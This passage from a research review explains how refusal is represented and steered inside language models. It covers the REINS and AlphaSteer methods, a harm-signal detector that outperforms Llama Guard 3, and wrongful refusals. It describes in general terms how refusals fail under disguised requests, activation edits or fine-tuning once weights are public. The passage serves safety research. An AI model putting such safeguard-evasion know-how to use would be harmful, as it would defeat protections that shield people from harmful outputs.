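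Those effects were often asymmetric. Strengthening behavior A could increase B, while strengthening B reduced A. Overlap alone can't produce this, because it is the same in both directions. The difference must arise in later computation, possibly from an inhibitory link. To establish that inhibition caused the losses in Phi-3 Mini, researchers would have to find features that help with arithmetic and become less active when refusal is strengthened, then show that holding those features at their normal values restores the scores.

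Later methods reduce the side effects mainly by steering more selectively. *AlphaSteer* (2025) steers activations towards refusal for harmful prompts and leaves them almost unchanged for harmless ones. General ability stays steady as refusals increase.

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that strengthening refusal features was unreliable when a harmful request was disguised as an ordinary task. Its method also zeroes the features that most support the harmful answer the model has begun to give. This produced many more safe refusals and largely preserved general ability. An optional check applies the method only to risky prompts, which further reduces side effects.

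The full name of REINS includes "inhibitory steering", but this refers to inhibition the engineers add, not a link they found in the model. If refusal features strongly inhibited the features behind a harmful answer, strengthening refusal should have been enough to suppress them. It was not, which is weak evidence that such inhibition is limited. However, Ding and colleagues worked with base models, and chat models may have stronger inhibitory links.

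### Abilities behind a refusal

Weakening a refusal adds no knowledge to a model, so if the model then answers correctly, it must have had the knowledge already. But this doesn't show that the refusal was inhibiting that knowledge, because the refusal may simply have scored higher than the answer, as alanine scored higher than methionine in the protein model. In that case, weakening the refusal would make the answer more likely without changing the answer's score. Most studies of refusal report only how often the model refuses, which can't distinguish the two cases.

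In both cases, developers can learn from a refusal how a model behaves under normal conditions, but not what it is able to do. Developers who publish a model's weights should assume that others can alter its activations, so they should judge the risk by what the model could do if its refusals failed. Unlearning could add protection, but current methods also seem to suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Refusal is a more dependable safeguard when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't access the activations, but the model can still fail to refuse harmful requests.

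Because models represent harm and refusal separately, developers can monitor harm as a second signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's own representation of harm. On one set of harmful requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, it identified 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests. Like the detectors used for unlearning, however, this one offers no protection once someone else has the weights. *HARC* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions more closely.

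The same signal could help with wrongful refusals, because the detector was also good at recognizing harmless requests that a model had refused. Raising the general tendency to refuse would make wrongful refusals more common. The refusal rate can also be a poor measure of safety in some settings. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, points out that studies of refusal usually check whether a model complies, not whether its response is good.
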